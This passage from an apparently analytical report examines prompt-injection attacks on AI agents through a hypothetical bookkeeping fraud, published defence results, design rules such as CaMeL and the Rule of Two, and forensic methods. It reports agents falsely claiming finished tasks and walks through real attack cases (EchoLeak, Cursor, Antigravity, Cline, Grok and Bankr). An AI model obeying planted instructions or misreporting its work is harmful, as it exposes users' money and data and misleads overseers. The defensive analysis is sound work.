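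Willison wrote that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later that month a researcher got past Opus 5 in auto mode in three or four of five runs, depending on the version of the attack. Three successes in five runs are compatible with a true rate from about 15% to 95%, so this is no better as an estimate than the result of zero. Willison (2026) also accepted a reader's point that the attack was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed a planted instruction. The two results can therefore both be right. This distinction matters more to a developer that has claimed success only against prompt injection than to a user who loses data.

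### What other developers publish

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) measures this risk mainly by the share of queries in which the model withstood an indirect injection. That share rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses to train its models, so Astra may resist GPT-Red better than it resists attackers who use other methods.

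OpenAI's 0.21% and Anthropic's 0.1% come from tests with different attacks, scenarios and safeguards, so they don't show that Fable 5.1 is twice as safe. A fair comparison requires running the same attacks on both models. Gray Swan has also tested Astra, but it updates its benchmark regularly, so the results are comparable only if both companies used the same version.

Readers can also easily pick the wrong figure from a single company's results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%. A bookkeeping firm that saw only the first number would underestimate its risk about 75-fold, because the danger to its clients comes from suppliers' emails and seldom from what its own employees type.

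How much a deployer learns may depend on which document it reads. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than its predecessor but gives no rate, while the full card includes the numbers. For Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the 9.2% figure came from a competitor's system card.

Published figures also go out of date quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the new model's system card again covers prompt injection. The September results come from a model that Anthropic replaced after ten weeks, and they may not apply to its successor.

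Developers change their tests too. OpenAI dropped two older injection tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Anthropic plans to make the stronger Shade attacker its main coding test, which will make its published rates look worse even if its models improve. Gray Swan found that some earlier results labelled "without thinking" came from models that had reasoned before answering, and Anthropic corrected them in September. A deployer may have relied on a wrong number in an earlier card through no fault of its own.

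### What a deployer can learn from a rate, or from silence

A developer that publishes an attack success rate above zero cannot later claim that it thought its model was immune. A deployer that has read the figure is also on notice, and cannot plan as if attacks never succeed. Whether the rate also counts as a promise depends on the contract.

The rate is also useful only to the extent that the test matches the deployment. The bookkeeping firm would need results for the model version it used, including any older model that answers some of the requests. It would need a test in which an agent calls tools, since coding and computer use gave such different results. It would also need to know whether the safeguards in the test were running in its own assistant. The firm couldn't rely on a browsing rate of 0% measured with auto mode on if its assistant had no auto mode.

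A developer that publishes no test results may never have tested its model, may have tested it and disliked the results, or may have good results that it shares only with customers who ask. A deployer should not treat the lack of published results as a sign of safety, but the clients could not treat it as proof of a weak model. The deployer can ask the developer for the figures, look for an outside test of the same model, or run its own test.

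To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed, a deployer running its own test would need to try about 300 different attacks without a single success. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000. A small firm might manage 300 with a hired tester but probably not 3,000, so it will usually have to depend on the developer's figures for rare failures.

If the developer says after the theft that it could have done nothing more, the clients could respond with the published tests. If its model was one of those with a 15-attempt rate between 24% and 53%, other companies had achieved much lower rates on the same attacks. The clients would still need to test the fraudster's invoice on one of the better models available at the time. If the model was as resistant as Fable 5.1, the developer has a better answer, though the investigator should then ask why an unusually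 resistant model failed. The fraudster may have been lucky or skilled, or the firm may have run the model in a way that nobody had tested.

The firm can also use the rate to estimate the expected loss before any attack. With $500,000 at stake, a hostile invoice costs the clients $500 on average if it succeeds 0.1% of the time, and $46,300 if it succeeds 9.26% of the time. The firm influenced the rate by choosing the model, and it determined most of the amount at stake by deciding how much money and how many records the assistant could reach.

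## Assessing the risk from private data, untrusted input and outward action

The same invoice, processed by the same model, would have done less damage if the bookkeeping firm had connected its assistant to fewer systems. An investigator therefore has to work out what harm the assistant's permissions made possible, and which controls would have limited the loss even after the model followed the fraudster's instructions.

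### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one system access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out, because together the three let an attacker steal the data.

For the theft to succeed, the attacker's text must reach the model, the model must fetch something worth stealing, and a tool must send it to the attacker. Removing any one of these steps prevents the theft, even if the attacker can fool the model. If the bookkeeping assistant never read outsiders' emails, the fraudster could not give it instructions. If it could not open the ledgers, it would have no records to send. If it had no way to send anything out, the records would stay inside the firm. This reasoning doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed, so it applies to weak and strong models alike.

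It depends on removing the part completely, which is harder than it sounds. Willison points out that any tool that can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link can send out stolen data in the web address. A single tool can also supply all three parts. One connection to the code-hosting site GitHub let an agent read comments from any member of the public, open private code and publish the result.

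The trifecta tests only for the risk of data theft. If the firm had denied its assistant access to the ledgers, the clients would have kept their records private and avoided the $200,000 loss, but the hidden text could still have led the assistant to pay the fraudster $300,000. Removing its access to email would have had the same result. Only blocking the suppliers' messages would have prevented both losses, but then the assistant could not have processed the invoices. Similarly, an agent that tidies a shared folder may see nothing confidential and still delete everything in it on a stranger's instructions.

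### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published that October, covers more of these harms. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file or a bank balance. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta's rule allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session. A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty prompt. An agent that needs all three properties should not act without a human's approval or some other reliable check.

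The bookkeeping assistant had all three, so the rule would have required a check on both the payment and the email. The rule covers the payment because a client's bank account is a sensitive system and paying changes its balance.

Meta illustrates the rule with an imaginary assistant called Email-Bot, which receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the contents of its user's inbox. The builder can let it read email only from trusted senders (leaving B and C), run it in a test environment with no real data (leaving A and C), or restrict it to trusted recipients and human-approved drafts (leaving A and B).

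Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes Meta's diagram of the rule, which labels every overlap of two properties "Safe" and the overlap of all three "Danger". The "Safe" label is too generous for every pair.

An agent that reads untrusted input and can take outward action, but has no access to private data or sensitive systems, can still send spam or delete whatever it can reach. Meta's example is a research assistant that browses the web without any saved logins, which does limit the harm to its user. But someone has to decide which systems count as sensitive, and a folder of drafts may not seem sensitive until an agent deletes its contents. The rule could treat anything whose loss would hurt as sensitive, but then applying it would mostly consist of deciding which systems meet that definition.

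With B and C, safety depends on the trusted inputs being trustworthy. A fraudster may have taken over the mailbox of a supplier on the firm's approved list, or the supplier may unknowingly forward a document that contains hidden text.

An agent with only A and B cannot act, but it can misinform someone who can. The assistant could falsely tell an employee that a supplier has changed banks, and the employee could then make the $300,000 payment by hand. Meta puts misinformation among the "lower consequence outcomes" that the rule does not cover, but it could cost a firm that pays bills as much as any other outcome.

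Meta qualifies the rule more carefully in its text than in its diagram. It claims only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences, and it warns that a compliant design can still fail when a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule is a good reason to require supervision of an agent with all three properties, but an agent with only two may still need some supervision.

### Controls that work after the model is fooled

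When the assistant requested the $300,000 payment, the payment service received a valid credential and paid. The credential identified the program making the request, but not whose instructions it was following. This is the confused deputy problem, with the assistant as the deputy. If nobody can make the assistant immune to this confusion, a designer can give it less authority or have another program check each use of that authority.

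Least privilege means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, shows why a spending limit alone does not achieve this. In its example, an invoice agent finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that the agent can continue its work. The seller is approved and the price is within the limit, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract. OpenAI recommends permissions tied to the task, with separate approval for any new commitment.

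The guide also suggests asking what worst action an agent can complete before someone else has to make a decision. The bookkeeping assistant could pay $300,000 to an account the firm had never used. A limit of $5,000 per payment would have made little difference, because the assistant could have made 60 payments. The limit has to cover the total over a day or a week, and the payment service has to enforce it, since a fooled model could ignore a limit set only in its instructions.

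Limiting the assistant to fixed recipients protects against both kinds of loss. The firm could let it pay only accounts that an employee has confirmed with the supplier by telephone, and email only addresses already on file. The assistant must not be able to add to either list. Hidden text could still inflate a payment, but the money would go to a real supplier, who would probably return it.

Sandboxing confines an agent to an environment where it cannot reach other files, programs or networks. It works well against malicious code but less well against the misuse of a permitted tool. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) points out that if the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send confidential data in an ordinary-looking message. The bookkeeping assistant caused both losses using only tools it was allowed to use.

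Limits on outgoing traffic block all but a few approved destinations. Willison thinks sending data out is usually the easiest of the three parts to restrict without making an agent much less useful. In June 2026 OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, which limits the requests ChatGPT can send out. It does not stop an injection from reaching the model or distorting an answer.

Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* records several products that leaked data despite such limits. Salesforce let Agentforce load images only from approved domains, but one of these had expired. Researchers registered it and received customer data in their server's logs. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only a short list of domains, but the list included Anthropic's own, so an attacker could have the agent upload the user's files there with the attacker's account key. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send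 email without approval only to the user's own inbox, but opening such a message could load an outside image whose address contained links to the user's files. A deployer could easily have believed that each of these limits worked, and only the supplier could have fixed some of them.

### Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

A more ambitious approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* how CaMeL builds on his earlier proposal to split an assistant into two models. A planning model receives only the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text, has no tools, and returns values that are never shown to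 the planning model.

The split alone does not prevent every attack. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document at the address in the meeting notes, an attacker who can edit the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address. The assistant then follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL closes this gap by having the planning model write its plan as a short program. The software that runs the program records where every value came from and checks a policy before each use of a tool. An address taken from an email counts as untrusted, as does anything derived from it. The policy might allow messages to known addresses and require the user's approval for any others.

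In the bookkeeping case, the employee's request to process the new invoices would become a program that fetches each invoice, extracts the supplier, the amount and the account number, and makes the payment. No step emails client records, so the hidden instruction to do so would have no effect. The payment is harder to protect because the program has to include it and the account number comes from the invoice. Only the policy could stop the $300,000 from going to the fraudster.

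*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) found a similar division in the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used set of agent tasks and planted attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. In the other 47, it could succeed through steps already in the plan.

#### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL also stops some legitimate work. Tallam and Miller gave its completion rate on AgentDojo as 67% in 2025. Later reruns produced much lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL blocked all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, or 30%. On the banking tasks, *The LLMbda Calculus* measured 37.5% with CaMeL's policies on and 67% to 71%, depending on the model, with them off, so the policies accounted for much of the drop in completed tasks there. Both papers compared CaMeL with a new design of their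 own, so their researchers had less reason than CaMeL's inventors to optimize its performance.

The new designs recovered much of the lost work. SecureClaw completed 59 of the 97 tasks, or 61%, and few attacks against it succeeded. Randori, the agent in *The LLMbda Calculus*, completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks with its protections on. It tests each plan on invented data and corrects any errors before it accesses the real account. It also lets the planning model declare in advance that the program may use a particular piece of untrusted data, such as an amount from a file.

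Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs against Randori. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced its contents. Without the advance declarations, Randori blocked this attack too, but its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% on one model and from 65% to 54% on another. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that other systems of this kind have failed on the same sort of task. When the user asks an agent to do what a document says, tracking the document's origin cannot show whether its contents are trustworthy.

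CaMeL also reduces task completion less when the model is better. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks shared by several agents. CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. These tests ran without any policies, so they measure the effect of fixing the plan in advance but not the effect of the restrictions that mattered so much in the banking tests.

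#### Where the protection runs out

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that connecting protected agents can undo the protection. Their system had three agents, all running CaMeL. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent included the summary in a request to a notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as its user's instructions and added the email to its plan.

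The researchers solved this by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and zero with the new channels. The zero result is limited evidence because the test used a fixed set of attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without any protection. The software's design is a better reason to trust the solution, because it stops outside data from entering the instruction channel.

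Agents that work through a screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), the planner writes a program with branches for everything it might meet, such as a notice asking the user to accept cookies. The protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models. An attacker could not add new actions but could still steer the agent into the wrong branch, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie notice. Policies help little here because the effect of a click depends on what is under it. A firm that wants enforceable rules should therefore connect its assistant directly to a payment service, since a request to that service specifies the account and the amount.

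#### The objection from ordinary work

*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) argues against strict isolation because many useful tasks depend on what an email says, and a design that ignores the email can't do them. The paper examines CaMeL's rule for payments on AgentDojo, which requires the user to supply the recipient's details. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill sent from a certain address, those details are in the email, so the rule blocks a legitimate payment. The rule can also be too lax. If the user asks the agent to repay Joe for a bouquet and the agent looks up the price online, a planted web page can inflate the amount, because the rule doesn't restrict where the amount comes from.

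A fixed plan also fails when circumstances change. An agent that repairs software cannot determine which file to open until it has read the error message. Xiang and colleagues note that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to revise its plan or its permissions, so isolation would probably lower completion rates more in less predictable work than it does on AgentDojo. They propose letting agents revise their plans, with a second model judging each revision from a structured description that contains no raw text an attacker could write. They concede that this approach cannot completely guarantee security.

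The objection is strong for open-ended assistants but weaker for bookkeeping, which is repetitive and already has trusted records. The firm could take the account number from its own supplier register and use the invoice only to identify the supplier and the amount. Most invoices come from existing suppliers, so most payments could go ahead without review. An employee would first review any payment to a new supplier or a changed account.

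### How well people check what agents do

Both the Rule of Two and CaMeL rely on human approval for difficult cases. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how well people do this. It hired 1,053 testers through a research company for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Each tester approved or refused the agent's commands, and at one point the software showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Anthropic says its automatic check, the classifier behind auto mode, would have blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

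The testers refused only six commands that the automatic check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers also became less attentive during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The firm's employees may do better than the testers, who were working in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. A bookkeeper may also understand a payment better than a programmer understands an unfamiliar command. Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it was about to make the automatic check its default. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't measure how often the testers or the check would have stopped a harmless one. Willison accepts that the check is better than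 constant approval requests, but notes that it misses 11% and prefers agents with no access to anything harmful.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar pattern in real work, following 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient with all code. Some may have learned that the agents' code was usually good, which would make part of the change reasonable.

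Often nobody reads an agent's request for approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, sometimes to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request did not make the consequences clear. For example, a user who approves a command to run a script called setup.py approves whatever the script contains.

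People refuse more often when the question is more substantial. Anthropic's users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Many of those rejections are probably about quality rather than danger, but they show that users read the plans.

The firm should therefore ask employees for approval rarely, and tell them what the action will do when it asks. Tallam and Miller suggest letting an agent read ordinary data freely, asking for a quick confirmation before it uses untrusted data to change something internal, and requiring stronger approval for email and wire transfers. In the bookkeeping case, an employee who sees "allow payment?" 60 times a day will probably click yes. A warning that $300,000 is about to go to an account not in the supplier register would give the employee a fair chance of stopping the payment. The warning has to be based on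 the register, because the invoice would show the fraudster's account as the right one.

### Permissions and controls in the bookkeeping case

These controls reduce the expected loss without changing the model. If the firm had capped total payments to unconfirmed accounts at $10,000 and blocked client records from leaving by email, the most the clients could lose to a hostile invoice would have fallen from $500,000 to $10,000. At the 9.26% attack success rate used earlier, their average loss would have fallen from $46,300 to $926.

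Who runs the agent determines who could have applied each control. OpenAI's guide says that a company running the agent on its own systems manages credentials and access, while the developer supplies the model's output. If the developer runs the whole platform, it takes on more of the security work, including protecting any credentials it stores. The customer still decides which data the agent may reach and which actions need approval. The guide also says that whoever deployed the agent "remains responsible for the outcome". OpenAI benefits from that view because it sells to deployers, and the guide does not determine legal liability.

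The table assumes, as in the example, that the developer supplies only the model. The bookkeeping firm is both the application builder and the deployer, so it could have applied the controls in the last two columns.

| Permission | Harm it allows | Control | Developer | Application builder | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read suppliers' emails | Hidden text changes what the model does | Training against injections, and a detector | Yes | Can add a detector | Can choose the model and switch on a detector |
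| Read suppliers' emails | Hidden text chooses which tools to use | A plan fixed in advance, with a separate model to read invoices | No | Yes | Only by choosing a product that works this way |
| Read client ledgers | The attacker obtains any client's records | Access to one client's ledger at a time, ending with the task | No | Yes | Yes, if the product allows it |
| Send email | Client records reach an outsider | Only addresses on file, and no ledger data in messages to suppliers | No | Yes | Yes, through the email service's settings |
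| Make payments | Money reaches a fraudster | Only accounts confirmed outside email, with a limit on the daily total | No | Yes | Yes, through the payment service's settings |
| Act without an employee's check | The loss is complete before anyone notices | Approval for new accounts, unusual amounts and any message containing records | No | Yes, by building the approval step | Yes, by setting the thresholds and assigning staff |

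## Reconstructing an attack and establishing who controlled what

The bookkeeping firm and the developer can each point to a control that the other left out. To assess these arguments, an investigator has to preserve the evidence, then establish whether the hidden text in the invoice caused the losses by tracing the events between them and ruling out other explanations. The investigator can then test which of the missing controls would have prevented the losses.

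### Preserving the evidence

An assistant's prompt may disappear when the task ends unless the application saves it, and companies often delete old logs on a schedule. The firm should therefore suspend the assistant and copy its records before anyone repairs anything. It should also keep the original invoice file, because a screenshot will not show white text on a white background.

| Record | What it can show | Who usually holds it |
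|---|---|---|
| Original email and invoice | Where the hidden text was and how it arrived | Deployer |
| Full prompt and output for each model call | Whether the text reached the model, and what the model's output called for | Application builder, and the developer while it keeps logs |
| Model version, settings and active safeguards | What an expert must rebuild to repeat the task | Developer, and partly the application builder |
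| Tool calls, credentials and approvals | Whether the assistant acted, and whether anyone checked | Application builder or deployer |
| Payment and email server records | What actually left the firm | Tool suppliers and deployer |

*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes what the developer and the victim can each see when an agent runs on a hosted model. The victim sees only the harm. The developer can log the input and output of each call, with the time and the customer's account, but cannot see what the tools then do.

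The clients know whose assistant paid the fraudster, but other victims may be harmed by an unknown agent. For these cases, Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised investigator place a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, then ask the developer to search a narrow period of its logs for that phrase. This could identify the agent only while it is still running.

A company that fears a lawsuit may prefer to keep no logs. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) proposes that whoever controls the logging be required to keep tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions. If those records are missing, a court could draw an adverse inference, assuming that they would have hurt the party that should have kept them. This seems fair as long as the court applies the inference record by record, since the deployer isn't responsible for records the developer deleted.

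### From the invoice to the payment

In the bookkeeping case, a complete trail would show the fraudster's email arriving, its text entering the prompt, the model's output calling the payment tool, and the money leaving. The fraudster's account number is the most useful link between the email and the payment. If the number appeared only in the hidden text before it appeared in the tool call, the model almost certainly copied it from there.

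The hostile text may have arrived through a channel other than email, in which case a search of only the customer's inbox would miss it. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test in which they put the text in the description of a €0.02 bank transfer. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could then show the customer a convincing phishing message.

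The assistant's own report of what it did is weak evidence. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had access to email and files. In several cases, an agent reported completing a task when the system's state showed it had not. For example, an agent said it had deleted confidential information that was still accessible. The investigator should check the payment service and the email server instead.

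Each harmful step also needs its own analysis. Yao would ask four questions of the log:

- Did a human set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's permissions?
- Was it a high-risk step that nobody confirmed?

The employee's request to process invoices connects naturally to a payment, but not to emailing client records to a stranger. Both steps were within the assistant's permissions, and nobody confirmed either. Yao developed these questions for agents that exceed or abandon their instructions, and none of his four worked cases involves an injection. An investigator can use the questions to find where the assistant left its task, but still has to find out why it did.

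### Ruling out other explanations

Finding hostile text does not prove that it had any effect. In August 2026 a Connecticut judge sanctioned Matthew Elliott, who was representing himself, for hiding instructions to AI systems in his court filings. The judge had noticed unusual white space on the printed pages, according to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026). But the court does not use AI, according to OECD's *Plaintiff Sanctioned for Attempted AI Prompt Injection in Connecticut Court* (2026), so the text had no system to affect there. As in the Brazilian case, the attempt alone was enough for a penalty, but clients seeking compensation have to prove that the text caused their loss.

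If a thief had used the firm's stolen credentials directly, the payment service would probably show a payment with no matching tool call in the assistant's log. If an employee had ordered the payment, the order should be in the prompt. Ordinary model error is harder to rule out, because it also produces an unwanted tool call.

In February 2026 an agent called Lobstar Wilde sent about $250,000 in cryptocurrency to a stranger on X. SetMyClaw's *An AI Agent Just Sent $250K to a Stranger on X* (2026) reports that the agent's builder, Nik Pash, denied that this was prompt injection. He blamed a crash that he said had erased the agent's memory of how much it held, so that it treated the request as routine. Even by his account, the transfer followed a stranger's request, so an investigator would want to know whether the same request would have worked on an agent with its memory intact.

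### What a replay can prove

In a replay, an expert gives the same model the same prompt, with dummy tools so that no money moves. The software picks each token partly at random, so the model may act differently each time, and the expert measures how often it repeats the disputed action. Suppose an expert replays the bookkeeping task 50 times and the model calls for the $300,000 payment in 12 runs. The measured rate is 24%, but with only 50 runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 13% to 38%.

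The replay shows that this invoice can cause the payment, but it doesn't establish a 76% chance that something else did. Because the payment has already happened, the expert needs to know how often it would happen without the hidden text, and should run the task another 50 times with the text removed. If *p* is the payment rate with the text and *q* is the rate without it, the probability that the text caused a given payment is about 1 − *q*/*p*. This exceeds one half, the usual standard of proof in a civil case, when *p* is more than twice *q*.

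Even if the second set of runs produced no payments, *q* could still be as high as about 6%, which would make the probability 75%. The log is better evidence, because a model that had never received the fraudster's account number could hardly have paid that account.

Fifty failed replays are weak evidence that the original attack failed, since an attack with a 1% success rate would fail in all 50 about 60% of the time.

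#### Causation by the developer or the firm

Even when the text clearly caused the loss, the clients have to connect the loss to something the developer or the firm failed to do. Courts usually start by asking whether the loss would have happened if that party had taken the missing precaution (the "but for" test).

Suppose the clients blame the developer for supplying the model without a detector. In tests, the attack succeeds in 12 of 50 runs without a detector and 3 of 50 with one. If the detector never helps an attack, it would have stopped about 75% of the attacks that succeeded without it (1 − 3/12). But with so few runs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 92%, so the developer could argue that the detector might well have made no difference. An expert should therefore run the test far more than 50 times, since 500 runs with the detector and 500 without it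 would narrow the range to about 63% to 83% if the success rates stayed the same.

The clients don't need such statistics against the firm. If the payment service had refused every account that an employee had not confirmed, it would have refused the fraudster's account whatever the model did. The lack of a detector and the lack of this rule can both be causes of the loss, since either precaution might have prevented it. But it is much easier to prove what a fixed rule would have done than what a better model would have, so the evidence will tend to look worse for whoever controlled the ordinary software. A court should be careful not to treat this stronger evidence of causation as a sign of greater fault.

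#### Rebuilding the system as it was

A replay is reliable only to the extent that it reproduces the original system. Other emails in the prompt, or anything the assistant had stored from earlier tasks, may have affected the result. Developers also update and withdraw hosted models, sometimes within weeks, while a lawsuit can take years. If a safeguard passed the request to an older model, as Anthropic's classifier did in the coding tests, the expert has to know which model answered.

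Once the developer has withdrawn or repaired a model, the developer may be the only party able to run the old version, and it has an interest in the outcome of the dispute. The parties could agree on a neutral expert to replay the attack on the old version, using the developer's computers. If the old version is unavailable, a replay on its successor shows little about what happened during the original attack.

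### EchoLeak: a flaw only the supplier could repair

Researchers at Aim Labs demonstrated EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft completed a patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025), and disclosed the flaw in June as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reported no evidence of malicious use.

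The attack depended on failures in Microsoft's safeguards. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes an email that evaded the classifier meant to catch injections and got around the removal of links. A customer could have given Copilot less data to read but could not have repaired either safeguard. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own systems and told customers they did not need to do anything.

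There was no known victim, so there was no loss for anyone to pay for. If a criminal had used the flaw in March 2025, Microsoft would already have known about it for weeks, but its customers probably would not have. A customer would also have needed Microsoft's records to prove a case against the company.

### Cursor and Antigravity: when the supplier calls it a known issue

Responsibility is less clear when customers connect the parts themselves. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs against Cursor, a coding tool, connected to Jira, which companies use to track problems in their software. A stranger's email to a support desk automatically became a Jira ticket. When a programmer asked Cursor to look at the ticket, it at least sometimes followed instructions in the ticket and sent out a secret access token.

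Cursor replied that this was "a known issue" and advised users to review each connector and choose only those that read trusted content. On that view, the deployer created the weak point by connecting a public inbox to a tool that could read its secrets. Willison points out that this advice is hard to follow because hostile text can get in by so many routes. Cursor could also have stopped the attack by requiring approval before the agent contacted an unfamiliar website.

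The database company Supabase was in a stronger position when researchers demonstrated a similar leak. Its connector, like GitHub's, could supply all three parts of the lethal trifecta, but its documentation recommended a read-only mode that would have blocked the route the researchers used. Willison still wanted a much more explicit warning. A deployer that ignored a clear recommendation would find it hard to blame the supplier for a leak by that route.

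Google controlled more of the chain in Antigravity, a coding tool with an agent that operates a browser. In November 2025 the security firm PromptArmor showed that hidden text on a web page could make Google's Gemini model collect a user's credentials and send them out through the browser. Antigravity's default settings blocked the usual way of opening the file that held the credentials, but the model read it with a command. The default list of permitted websites also included one where an attacker could collect the stolen data.

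Google supplied the model, the tool and the defaults. It listed data theft through the browser agent among "known issues" that it was working to fix, so reports of it were ineligible for a reward. Users could have kept valuable credentials away from the agent, but few would have thought to check Google's list of websites. Such weaknesses persist, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, with Claude for Chrome among the targets.

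In both the Cursor and the Antigravity demonstrations, the supplier's reply is useful evidence for a later victim because it proves that the supplier knew about the danger, regardless of what it shows about the user's choices.

### Cline: an attack through a deployer's own workflow

Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, was attacked in February 2026 and published an unusually candid *Post-mortem* (2026). In December 2025 the company had set up a Claude agent to sort the problem reports that anyone could post on its GitHub page, and had allowed the agent to run commands. Instructions in a report's title could make the agent run an attacker's code. The attacker could then plant files for a nightly release job to load, and that job had access to the tokens Cline used to publish its software.

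Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1. Cline did not act on the report until Khan made the flaw public on February 9, and then removed the agent within 30 minutes. It also tried to cancel the exposed tokens but deleted the wrong one. On February 17, someone used the token that was still active to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate AI agent that users had not asked for. The release was available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads.

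Cline established the extent of the harm by comparing the release file by file with the previous version. The main program was unchanged, and the only addition was the command that installed OpenClaw. The evidence of how the attacker got the token is less direct. Cline explains how an injection could have exposed it, while *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a particular GitHub report with an injection in its title. Khan says he tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's code, according to the AI Incident Database.

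The final step was an ordinary use of a stolen credential. An investigator who examined only that step would have grouped the attack with the Drift breach and missed the prompt injection that apparently made the theft possible.

Cline could have stopped the attack by not letting the agent run commands, answering Khan's report or deleting the right token. A model more resistant to prompt injection might also have stopped it, but Cline blamed its own set-up, which it compared to letting every GitHub user run commands on its system. Cline removed the agent and stopped using long-lived publishing tokens. It rated the effect on users as low and did not mention compensation in its account.

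### Grok and Bankr: a theft through two connected agents

In May 2026, an attacker stole cryptocurrency from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot. Bankr's agent carries out cryptocurrency transactions on instructions written in ordinary language, including posts on X. The attacker first gave the wallet a digital membership token that reportedly widened its power to make transfers, then posted a message in Morse code, which Grok decoded in a public reply addressed to Bankr's agent. The agent treated the reply as an instruction and sent the attacker 3 billion DRB tokens, worth roughly $155,000 to $200,000, according to CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026).

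The public record of the transfer is firm evidence of the loss, but the evidence of its cause is weaker. The attacker's message was gone before CryptoSlate could examine it, and nobody can run a faithful replay without the exact text. Grok's published reply is still crucial evidence, because Bankr's agent acted on it.

According to CryptoSlate, xAI could have checked Grok's replies for anything resembling a command to another program. Bankr could have reviewed the wallet's new powers, limited the amount and recipients of transfers, or required human confirmation. Bankr's founder, known as 0xDeployer, also admitted that an earlier version of the agent had ignored all replies from Grok in order to prevent this kind of attack. The company lost that safeguard when it rewrote the agent.

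This admission makes causation unusually easy to prove against Bankr, because the old rule would have blocked the reply whatever it contained. The case against xAI is weaker. Decoding Morse code is harmless in itself, and the reply could move money only because Bankr accepted public posts as orders.

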